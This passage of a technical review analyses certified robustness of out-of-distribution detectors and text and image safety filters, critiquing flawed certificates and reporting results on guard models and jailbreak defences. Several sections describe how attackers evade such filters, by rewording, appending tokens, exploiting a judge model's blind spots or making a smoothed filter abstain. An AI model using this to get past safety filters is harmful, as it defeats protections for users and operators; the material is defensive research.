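ProoD's guarantee barely reduces accuracy, and its last two figures are so close that no attack of this size could do much more damage. But a guaranteed AUC of 53% is barely better than guessing, and for CIFAR-100 the guaranteed AUC was about 20% or lower on all four off-distribution test sets. An operator also needs a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that if the threshold lets through 95% of ordinary images, no current method, including theirs, can guarantee a useful rejection rate for attacked off-distribution images. The guarantee also does not cover attacks on ordinary images.

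### What DISTRO certifies

The interval-based guarantees require a specially trained network. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use randomized smoothing to obtain a bound for any classifier. They average its confidences over noisy copies of the input. Let p be the highest average confidence at x. If p is above one half, then at every input within σΦ⁻¹(p) of x, the highest average confidence is at most

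p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

The bound follows from the Lipschitz constant of the averaged confidence, which is √(2/π)/σ. For p = 0.6, it limits the confidence to 80% within a distance of 0.25σ. Above about p = 0.66, the limit exceeds 100% and has no effect. There is no bound when p is one half or less, even though a good detector's confidence on unfamiliar images should be in that range.

Franco and colleagues score each image, ordinary or off-distribution, by its bound, or give it zero, the lowest possible score, if it has none. They compute what they call a guaranteed AUC from these scores. But the bound depends only on p and rises with it, so apart from sampling error, this AUC measures how well the averaged confidence separates the two kinds of image when nobody attacks them. It is not a lower limit on the AUC under attack, which would require one fixed distance r and an upper limit on the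 averaged confidence for every off-distribution image. The Lipschitz result of Salman and colleagues provides such an upper limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), even when p is below one half. For example, an average confidence of 30% can rise to at most 49% within a distance of 0.5σ.

The DISTRO detector combines a diffusion denoiser, a classifier trained with outlier exposure and ProoD's discriminator. On CIFAR-10, it had 95.5% accuracy and an AUC without attack of 98.7%, the same as ProoD. Its smoothing-based "guaranteed" AUC was 89.0%, compared with 52.4% for ProoD, but this figure is not a real guarantee. The interval-based AUC, which is a real guarantee, was 59.5%, practically identical to ProoD's 59.6%, because it comes from the discriminator that both systems share.

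The denoiser improved results against actual attacks. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, DISTRO's AUC was 83.2% and ProoD's was 64.2%. The lead shrank to 7 points when Franco and colleagues retrained all the methods with the same architecture. Some of the lead may also be due to weak attacks, since they note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. The smoothing bound applies to the average over many noisy copies of an image, but DISTRO labels an image from a single denoised copy.

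### Attacks on detectors in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work adds a detector to a finished classifier without retraining it. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small perturbations change a familiarity score less for ordinary images than for off-distribution ones. Its detector, PRO, searches near each input for the lowest score and uses that in place of the original.

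Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) found in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that PRO offers little protection against an attacker who raises the score of an off-distribution image. Their detector, ROSS, computes the score for 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the copies' scores become more alike. The table shows AUCs, averaged over several test sets, under attacks that raise the scores of off-distribution images.

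| Detector | CIFAR-10, up to 4/255 | CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| PRO, best version | 48% | 20% | 9% |
| ROSS, best version | 75% | 59% | 45% |

Even these figures may be too favourable to ROSS, because Stoica and colleagues computed the attack's gradients on the underlying score, without the noise and the median. An attacker who knows about ROSS could average the gradients over noisy copies, as the Shadow Attack does. The noise also does not provide a useful certificate. At ROSS's noise level of 0.1, a unanimous vote of 25 copies would certify a radius of only 0.07, while a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.7.

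An attacker who knows the defence can be much more effective. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a detector on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. The detector's AUC was 97.7% without attack, 76.2% under ordinary projected gradient descent and 67.1% under an attack designed to account for every part of the defence, with changes of up to 8/255.

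The alternative is still to retrain the network. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) combines adversarial training with a method that makes the training loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. Averaged over five attacks and a test without attack, their detector's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 10 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. The average does not show how well the detector performs against the strongest of the five attacks, which is the one an attacker would choose.

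Researchers also disagree about how a detector should classify an ordinary image that someone has attacked. Li, Chang and Chen want it to count as ordinary, to avoid needless alarms. *TriScore* (2026), which tests a new detector on ImageNet with ten attacks, counts attacked images as off-distribution. Results under the two conventions are not comparable, because flagging an attacked image is an error under the first but correct under the second.

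### Discarding noisy copies before the vote

An operator might also combine detection with smoothing by discarding noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves that the usual formula for the certified radius is then invalid. The formula gives a larger radius only because the remaining copies agree more often.

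Their counterexample has one input number, two labels and noise with σ = 1. The base classifier gives the label 0 to negative numbers and 1 to positive ones, and its confidence exceeds 90% only below −1 and above 1. The filter keeps only those confident copies. At the input −0.1, the calculation is as follows:

| Outcome for a noisy copy | Share of all copies | Share of kept copies |
|---|---|---|
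| Below −1, label 0 | Φ(−0.9) = 18.4% | 57.6% |
| Above 1, label 1 | Φ(−1.1) = 13.6% | 42.4% |
| Discarded | 68.0% | – |

For a 57.6% share of the kept votes, the usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. But by symmetry the vote is tied at zero, only 0.1 away, and the label is 1 at 0.01, which lies well within the supposed radius.

The proof behind the usual formula limits how fast the probability of a fixed outcome, such as "kept and labelled 0", can change as the input moves. It does not cover the share of kept copies labelled 0, because that share is a ratio of two probabilities and its denominator also changes. The filter increases the majority without moving the boundary. Without the filter, 54% of the copies receive the label 0, which gives the correct radius of 0.1.

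The correction is to count the discarded copies in the total. Let sA be the probability that a noisy copy survives the filter and receives the leading label, and sB the same probability for the runner-up. The filtered vote keeps its label within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(sA) − Φ⁻¹(sB)).

In the example, this is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. In practice, the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound on sA and an upper confidence bound on sB, and needs no extra runs of the classifier.

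The difference can be large when the filter is strict. Suppose it discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the rest are classified as "cat" and 10% as "dog". With σ = 0.5 and no sampling error, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.64. The true shares of all copies are 9% and 1%, which give a radius of 0.25.

Khilji and colleagues also tested the released image model of AuditVotes, a defence that keeps only copies with a confidence above 90% and uses the invalid formula. The table shows the share of images that received a correct label and a radius above 0.5 at σ = 0.25. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set of the same kind as CIFAR-10.

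| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, usual formula (invalid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, corrected formula | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

The filter seemed to raise certified accuracy by about 20 points but actually lowered it. In a search on 128 images, Khilji and colleagues also found real errors inside the invalid radii, 12 label changes that they confirmed statistically. Because these images were a selected group, the result does not show how common such changes are.

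The usual formula remains valid if the set of copies that the filter keeps is convex. The valid images form a convex set, so an operator could safely discard copies with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, though at σ = 0.5 practically no noisy copy of a photograph would pass this filter. A confidence threshold generally keeps a set that is not convex; in the counterexample, the set consists of two separate pieces. For arbitrary filters, the vote shares among the kept copies guarantee no radius, because for any majority short of unanimity, some filter produces that majority arbitrarily close to a decision boundary.

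Abstention in the standard smoothing algorithm does not cause this problem, because the algorithm counts every copy before deciding whether the majority is large enough.

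## Certificates for text and image safety filters

A text filter receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Gaussian noise cannot meaningfully be added to them. A language model numbers its tokens in an arbitrary order, so token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000, and there is no token 5,000.3. Texts also vary in length, while Euclidean distance compares inputs with the same number of coordinates.

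Smoothing can work with other kinds of randomness, as long as two similar inputs often produce the same random copies. For text, an algorithm can mask tokens (replace them with a blank symbol), delete them, or substitute others. The certificate then gives the number of tokens an attacker can change without changing the filter's decision.

### The masking bound

For a text of n tokens, the algorithm keeps s tokens chosen at random, masks the rest and runs the base classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

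Now an attacker replaces d tokens. If a copy hides all d of them, it is identical to the copy of the original text with the same positions masked, so the base classifier gives both the same label. Only copies that show at least one replaced token can change their vote. Of the C(n, s) ways to choose the visible tokens, C(n − d, s) avoid every replaced one. No label's share of the vote can therefore shift by more than

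Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

If each copy of a 100-token text keeps 10 tokens visible, one replaced token appears in 10% of the copies. With two replaced tokens, the share of copies that show at least one of them is Δ = 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 0.19. A filter with two labels keeps its decision as long as the leading label's share of the copies exceeds one half by more than Δ.

| Replaced tokens | Largest shift of the vote | Share needed for a certificate |
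|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.53 | impossible |

With seven or more replaced tokens, even a unanimous vote could fall below one half. Showing fewer tokens raises the maximum number of replacements that a unanimous vote can certify, from 3 with 20 visible tokens to 12 with 5 and 49 with 1. With half the tokens visible, it cannot certify any.

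However, the base classifier has to recognise a harmful message from the few tokens that remain. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies safe-or-harmful decisions in this way and describes the same trade-off. It chooses the number of visible tokens by trying several values on a validation set.

The bound is cautious because it assumes the model is fooled on every copy that contains a replaced token. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search rankings, points out that a few of the attacker's words are usually not enough to fool the model. But a certificate must also hold in the cases where they are enough.

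The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, does depend on how attacks behave. SmoothLLM changes random characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses, and its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rates of two known attacks declined exponentially with the number of changed characters instead of dropping abruptly to zero. It proposes the weaker assumption that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. An attacker can violate either assumption by designing a prompt to survive such changes, whereas the masking bound holds for any replacement of d tokens.

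### Deleting words

Masking certifies robustness only to word replacements. If an attacker inserts a word at the beginning, every later word moves by one position, and the masked copies no longer match those of the original text.

Randomly deleting words avoids this problem. Suppose the algorithm labels a text by a vote over many copies, with each word deleted from each copy independently with probability p. If an attacker replaces d words, all the replacements are deleted from a copy with probability p^d, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. Any label's share of the vote therefore changes by at most 1 − p^d. If the attacker inserts d words, a label with share q keeps a share of at least p^d · q. At a deletion rate of 90%, a unanimous vote can certify the label against up to six replacements or six insertions.

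*CERT-ED* (2024) uses a fixed deletion rate. It had higher accuracy and certified more altered texts than the masking method RanMASK on four of five datasets. On short news items averaging 38 words, masking did better at rates above 90%, probably because the masks preserve the positions of the remaining words.

A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that about the same number of words is left in every long text. For film reviews, this number was 23. A 1,000-word review then has a deletion rate of 97.7%, at which a unanimous vote can certify up to 29 replacements. An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate, so the fixed-rate proof no longer applies. AdaptDel instead checks every combination of insertions, deletions and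 replacements up to a given total. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of remaining words separately for each range of lengths.

The table gives each method's accuracy without attack, followed by its average certified radius (ACR), measured in words. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model. The masking radii cover only replacements, while the others also cover insertions and deletions.

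| Task (average length) | No smoothing | Masking | Fixed-rate deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings, Yelp (134 words) | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.6 | 58.6%, 0.8 | 57.0%, 1.0 | 56.2%, 0.8 |
| Film reviews, IMDB (231 words) | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.3 | 88.3%, 2.4 | 88.0%, 2.9 | 88.1%, 2.8 |
| Spam, SpamAssassin (228 words) | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.1 | 97.8%, 5.0 | 97.7%, 6.3 | 96.9%, 12.4 |
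| Unreliable news, LUN (270 words) | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.8 | 98.2%, 4.9 | 97.9%, 5.7 | 95.1%, 10.7 |

Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In their results, each additional permitted edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly ten million, so this increase corresponds to only four or five more edits.

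How much accuracy falls depends on how often a text repeats the evidence for its label. AdaptDel still recognised spam with 97.7% accuracy when an average of 11 words were left from each 228-word e-mail. On Yelp, where the classifier must tell four stars from five, the same minimum deletion rate of 95% reduced accuracy to 48%. Long spam e-mails are therefore a favourable case, whereas a short request for dangerous instructions may be harmful because of one or two words, which deletion would remove from most copies.

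### Why CluCERT's radii are not guarantees

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give larger certificates against word replacement. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The algorithm then replaces random words with synonyms to make 1,000 copies, groups the copies by meaning, and counts only the votes from the largest group.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, the mean radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews and 3.51 for news items, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for masking. Accuracy without attack, measured on a different model, was 91.0% and 84.3%, compared with 84.2% and 82.3% for masking. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the unsmoothed model, so the loss of accuracy from smoothing is unknown.

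The method departs from the masking bound in several ways that make its radii unreliable:

- The radius applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, and one edit may change which words the language model keeps.
- The proof requires that a hidden word have no influence on the copy. CluCERT replaces the word with one of its synonyms, and these depend on the word.
- The calculation multiplies Δ by an estimate of how much a visible change matters, and it assumes that the attacker's words matter no more than average.
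- The vote leaves out all copies outside the largest group.

Assuming average importance can produce a false certificate. Suppose 10 of 100 tokens stay visible in each copy, and the base classifier labels a copy "harmful" whenever one particular word is visible, and in 51% of the other copies. The share of "harmful" labels is then 56%. CluCERT's approximation reduces this share by a tenth of its value, to just over 50%, and certifies the message against one replacement. But an attacker who replaces that particular word lowers the share to 46%, and the filter lets the message through.

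Leaving out copies is the same error that Khilji and colleagues found in a Gaussian defence. Suppose the largest group contains half of the copies, and 90% of that half vote "harmful". Within the group, "harmful" leads by 80 points, which would certify four replacements in the 100-token example. Among all the copies, it leads by only 40 points, which is enough for two.

### Penalties and Lipschitz bounds on word embeddings

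Gradient regularisation has the same problem with text as Gaussian noise, because a loss has no gradient with respect to a word. It does have a gradient with respect to the word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the word, so a penalty on that gradient can make the loss flat around the embeddings of the training texts. But only isolated points in embedding space correspond to words, and an attacker who types text can reach only those points.

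A certified radius in embedding space protects a text against word changes only if it reaches the embeddings of other words. Suppose each replacement word lies 0.5 from the original. Then m replacements move the text by 0.5√m, and a radius of 1.16 covers up to five of them. If the nearest replacement lies 2 away, the same radius covers none. An insertion can move the text much further. One new word at the start of a 100-word text puts a different word in every position, and if the old and new words at each position are typically 2 apart, the text moves by about 2√100 = 20.

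The size of the gradient also depends on the scale of the embeddings, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves all predictions unchanged, but makes the gradient ten times smaller and the squared penalty a hundred times smaller. Unless something fixes this scale, training could therefore reduce the penalty without making any word change safer.

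Several smoothing methods also work in embedding space. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. *Text-CRS* (2023) combines random changes to the embeddings with random reordering to cover synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. However, Huang and colleagues note that certificates in embedding space typically do not cover every text within even one edit of the input.

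A Lipschitz bound can avoid the translation if it limits how much the score changes per edited character or word. Huang and colleagues describe one such method, by Rocamora and colleagues, which needs no random copies. It works for convolutional networks but not for transformers, and its accuracy is much lower and its certified sizes much smaller than those of smoothing.

Evidence on gradient penalties for text is mostly indirect. The closest comparison in *AdaptDel* is with FreeLB, which trains a classifier on small adversarial changes to its embeddings. A gradient penalty approximates a single step of this training. *AdaptDel* reports attacks on 200 texts from each dataset, with each attack stopped after 3,000 queries or two hours.

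| Task and attack | FreeLB, before and after | AdaptDel, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler (word replacement) | 94.0%, 10.0% | 86.0%, 48.5% |
| Film reviews, CLARE (replacement, insertion and deletion) | 94.0%, 73.5% | 89.0%, 66.5% |
| Spam, TextFooler | 97.0%, 51.0% | 96.0%, 94.0% |
| Spam, CLARE | 97.0%, 96.0% | 97.0%, 93.5% |

FreeLB did slightly better against CLARE but much worse against TextFooler. So flatness around the embeddings can help against some word changes but not others. These figures are not certificates, even for the smoothed classifier.

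### When an oracle judges the responses

Gaussian noise can be added to images, so smoothing can protect the image input of a vision-language model, which generates a text response from an image and a text. The output is harder to handle because smoothing takes a vote over a small set of labels, and two responses rarely match word for word.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a second language model, the oracle, to label each of a vision-language model's responses "harmful" or "harmless". They keep the prompt fixed, make many noisy copies of the image, and count the oracle's labels for the responses. The vision-language model and the oracle together form the base classifier, so the usual Gaussian certificate applies to the oracle's label.

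What this says about the responses themselves depends on the oracle's error rate ε. Let p be the true share of harmless responses and q the share that the oracle labels harmless. If the oracle mislabels both kinds equally often, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the true share is 94%. Errors of this kind push the measured share towards one half, so when q exceeds one half, the true share is at least q. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius calculated from q is then valid for any ε below one half, even if ε is unknown.

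This conclusion fails if the oracle makes one kind of error more often. Suppose 55% of the responses are harmful, and the oracle misses a fifth of them but never mislabels a harmless one. It then labels 56% of the responses harmless, so the certified label is "harmless" although most responses are harmful. The oracle's overall error rate here is only 11%. An attacker might also look for harmful responses that the oracle tends to miss.

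The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 and Llama 3.2, with Gemma 2 as the oracle, on 40 harmful prompts from earlier work on image jailbreaks. Seferis and colleagues report the radii mostly as ratios and describe the average radius with 10,000 copies as similar to that of image classifiers. At σ = 0.5, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.6, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value in a 224-by-224 colour image by about one grey level.

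On LLaVA, 100 noisy copies gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 gave. On four data-centre processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, while an ordinary response took about 1.6 seconds. For at least one prompt, the model gave mostly harmful responses under noise, so there was no harmless majority to certify.

The certificate covers only changes to the image, so the attacker can still reword the prompt. As with any smoothed classifier, it also does not cover the model's response to the noise-free image.

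### Changing text and image together

Some text and images are harmful only in combination. The caption "Look how many people love you" is harmless, and so is a picture of an empty landscape, but together they can be an insult. A filter for such content has to judge the text and image together, and an attacker can change both.

Separate certificates for text and image do not guarantee robustness when both change at once. Suppose the filter labels 75% of the copies "unsafe", with the text masked as in the 100-token example and σ = 0.5 for the image. Replacing two tokens can lower this share to 56%, and an image change of length 0.3 can lower it to 53%. Either change alone leaves a majority labelled "unsafe", but both together can lower the share to 37%.

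In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact joint worst case. They apply the Neyman–Pearson argument used for Gaussian noise to pairs of randomly altered texts and noisy images. Their base classifier is LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that checks inputs against a written safety policy. They selected 400 memes that it labelled unsafe as a whole but safe when given only the picture or only the text.

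In the main threat model, the attacker may change the image and append tokens to the text, but may not alter the existing words. The algorithm therefore randomly replaces tokens only in the appended part. The table shows how much accuracy the smoothed filter keeps on these memes when the noise covers the whole text or only the appended part.

| Text noise covers | Image noise σ | No tokens replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
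|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0 | 100% | 75.7% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| Whole text | 1.0 | 88.6% | 68.1% | 32.9% | 2.4% |
| Appended part | 0 | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 88.8% |
| Appended part | 1.0 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |

With 25% replacement, the joint certificates covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, or an image radius of 3.76 together with one appended token. Separate text and image certificates averaged 3.26 tokens and a radius of 3.99. These averages come from about 100 memes for which at least one method certified something. If the attacker could change any token, the average fell to 0.33 tokens for the joint certificate and 1.02 for the text-only certificate. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make the model classify an unsafe meme as safe.

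With σ = 0.5, the filter certified only 38% of memes for three appended tokens and an image change of length 0.5. With five or more appended tokens, it could certify almost none.

### The price of a very low threshold

The image radii are larger than a majority vote could certify, because the smoothed filter blocks an input when more than 0.0046% of its copies receive the label "unsafe". This is about one copy in 22,000. For a threshold τ, the image-only radius is

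R = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

At a threshold of one half, the second term is zero. At 0.0046%, it adds 3.9σ to every radius.

The threshold helps with text in the same way. If an attacker appends three tokens and the algorithm masks each with probability 25%, all three disappear in only 1.6% of the copies. That is too few to win a majority vote, but it is 340 times the threshold. Delattre and colleagues replace tokens at random instead of masking them, which gives larger certificates here.

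In their own attack on 20 examples, changes at the certified limits raised the average share of "safe" votes to 74%. A majority vote would typically have passed these inputs, but the low threshold still blocked them.

A filter this sensitive may block many harmless inputs. If the base classifier flags one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless picture, the smoothed filter blocks the picture. Delattre and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and all the memes in their main test are unsafe, so a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

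The threshold also affects how many copies the operator needs. The certificate guarantees that an attacked input's unsafe share stays above 0.0046%, but the operator still has to detect it. With 10,000 copies, an input just above the threshold produces no unsafe votes in 63% of cases. The operator needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of at least one unsafe vote. The fastest certification that Delattre and colleagues report took 44 seconds for 10,000 copies, so 100,000 copies would take more than seven minutes per input at that speed.

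They also tested random removal of words and image patches on about 100 of the memes. The average share of "unsafe" votes fell to 12% when half of each input remained, and to 3% when a tenth remained. They report that no meme exceeded the threshold, but the average could not be 12% if every share were below 0.0046%, so this comparison must have used a higher threshold. Even with the 0.0046% threshold, removal would certify little. A single changed token or patch is visible in half of the copies when half of the input remains, and in a tenth when a tenth remains, so it could account for every unsafe vote on a typical meme.

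## What the guarantees leave open when an attacker chooses the input freely

Someone who wants to get a message past a safety filter can reword it, translate it, change its format or approach the subject differently. With the best methods in the previous section, text certificates cover only 1 to 12 changed words on average. A translation changes nearly every word, and a message on a new topic has no original from which to count changes.

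### One paraphrase against the budget

Even a harmless paraphrase of a single sentence can exceed the budget. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which are language models trained as safety filters. One guard model gave the response "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 out of 1. It gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe, although both are refusals.

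Turning the first sentence into the second takes at least six insertions, deletions or replacements, and the first sentence has only seven words. In principle, a certificate based on random deletion can cover six replacements if it deletes 90% of the words and every copy gets the same label. But at that rate, 48% (0.9⁷) of the copies of a seven-word sentence are empty. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so the other label can get at most 52% of the votes, and certifying even one replacement requires more than 60%. A lower deletion rate leaves fewer copies empty, but each changed word then affects more copies. No deletion rate can certify more than one replacement for the label that the empty copies do not receive.

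The paraphrase above caused a false alarm, which does not help an attacker. In the main experiment, where a language model paraphrased many responses, changes from unsafe to safe were more common. At least one paraphrase changed the label for fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard model had confidently labelled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those confidently labelled unsafe, across the six models tested. These percentages are probably based on few unsafe responses, and some of the originals may have been harmless, in which case the new label corrected an error. The results still suggest that ordinary rewording can reverse a confident decision to block.

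Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. This resembles gradient regularisation, but it penalises sensitivity to rewording rather than to small numerical changes. The average rate of label changes fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by one to three points for five of the six models. Using the average score of each group of paraphrases as the training target reduced label changes the most, but it also pushed the models towards labelling everything safe, and accuracy fell.

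The benefit carried over only partly to styles not included in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. LLaMA Guard's rate of label changes fell from 58% to 37% for responses it confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% for those it confidently rated safe. Granite Guardian's rates changed in the same directions, from 20% to 17% for the unsafe group and from 19% to 27% for the safe group.

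### Only one kind of error helps the attacker

An attacker gains nothing by making a harmless message look harmful. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) note in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that this holds for spam, malware and hate speech filters. Such filters therefore need certificates only for the inputs they block.

Suppose a filter blocks an input x when its score g(x) plus an adjustable number τ is above zero. Raising τ enlarges the certified radii of blocked inputs but also makes the filter block more harmless inputs. In the limit, the filter blocks everything.

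A one-sided guarantee can be much easier to compute. A gradient alone normally guarantees nothing, because the score may curve downwards. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this with a network whose score is a convex function, which never falls below any of its tangents. For every changed input x′,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖ ‖x′ − x‖.

With τ = 0, the filter therefore keeps blocking at every distance below g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖. For example, a score of 2 and a gradient of length 0.5 give a radius of 4. Calculating this radius requires no noisy copies, and there is no chance of a false certificate. Curvature can only raise the score above the tangent, so it can't stop the filter from blocking within that radius. For harmless inputs, the same rise can push the score over the threshold, so the argument gives them no certificate.

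The inputs that the filter passes form a convex set, so a straight path that leaves the set never re-enters it. If the set is bounded, the filter blocks everything far enough away, which is a cautious default for unfamiliar inputs. However, a convex set may fit the harmless data badly. To allow more complicated shapes, Pfrommer and colleagues first apply a simple transformation to the input and divide the radius by the transformation's Lipschitz constant. They tested the design on images of malware files and on small photographs, but not on text. The radius is still a distance between lists of numbers, so it does not cover a complete rewrite of the input.

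### What abstention costs legitimate users

A smoothed filter can treat abstention as a block. It then passes a message only if the vote shows, with high confidence, that most random copies look harmless, so it blocks a message for which an attacker has split the vote evenly. If an attacker changes a message that the filter rightly blocks but stays within the certified distance, most random copies of the changed version still count as harmful. Each attempt therefore gets through with probability at most α, usually 0.001.

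Legitimate users are worse off under this rule whenever their messages split the vote. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter blocks all the harmful ones.

| Abstention rate on harmless messages | Harmless messages blocked per day | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 119,880 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 33% |

Cohen and colleagues measured the first two rates on ImageNet, with 100 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. A text filter with two labels may abstain more or less often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the third rate, which is the share of ordinary traffic that a recent Anthropic filter refused. A smoothed filter that abstained on 1% of harmless messages would refuse about twenty times as many as Anthropic's filter.

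The filter would also block unfamiliar messages more often, because votes are more likely to split on them. If 5% of harmless messages are in an unfamiliar dialect, and the filter abstains on 12% of those and 1% of the rest, messages in that dialect make up 39% of the harmless messages blocked.

An operator can instead send doubtful messages to a stronger filter. In Anthropic's system, a first stage that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which leads to refusals in roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. Anthropic says the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because they do not immediately become refusals. A certified first stage would lose part of its guarantee, because an attacker who made it abstain would reach the second stage, and the outcome would depend on how robust that stage was.

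### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make a text filter reliable against human adversaries. In a deliberately simple task, a language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier rejected continuations in which a character was injured. The adversaries could make any number of changes to both the excerpt and the continuation.

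The training had three rounds. Contractors first wrote adversarial examples by hand, then a language model paraphrased them, and finally contractors rewrote texts with software that suggested replacement words and highlighted the most influential ones. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues added the examples found so far to the training data and trained a new classifier. They then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure.

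| Contractors' equipment | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure, but finding one still took less than an hour. The later failures were also somewhat milder on average, with injuries implied rather than described, but the researchers themselves could still construct examples with direct injuries.

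This difference did not appear on a test set drawn from the usual distribution. Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious texts, with or without adversarial training. A classifier could therefore miss only about 0.1% of such texts even though someone looking for failures found one every 13 minutes.

The low miss rate depended on a very cautious threshold, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the stories, because the language model could write another continuation, and human raters found the filtered text about as good as the unfiltered text. A filter on users' requests cannot replace a blocked request, so the same threshold would be far more disruptive there.

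The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues attribute many of its failures to limited ability. They expected larger models to do substantially better but remain in a similar situation. Later evaluations of guard models support their expectation that the situation would remain similar.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts but only 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

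Part of the reported gap between the two sets comes from their composition. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that passes everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns use Young's totals to separate out the harmful prompts. They give ranges because the results depend on how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each model passed.

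| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
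| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for the strongest models, which caught most of the harmful public prompts but at most about half of the new ones. LlamaGuard 3 8B's apparent loss of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, because the model missed most harmful prompts in both sets.

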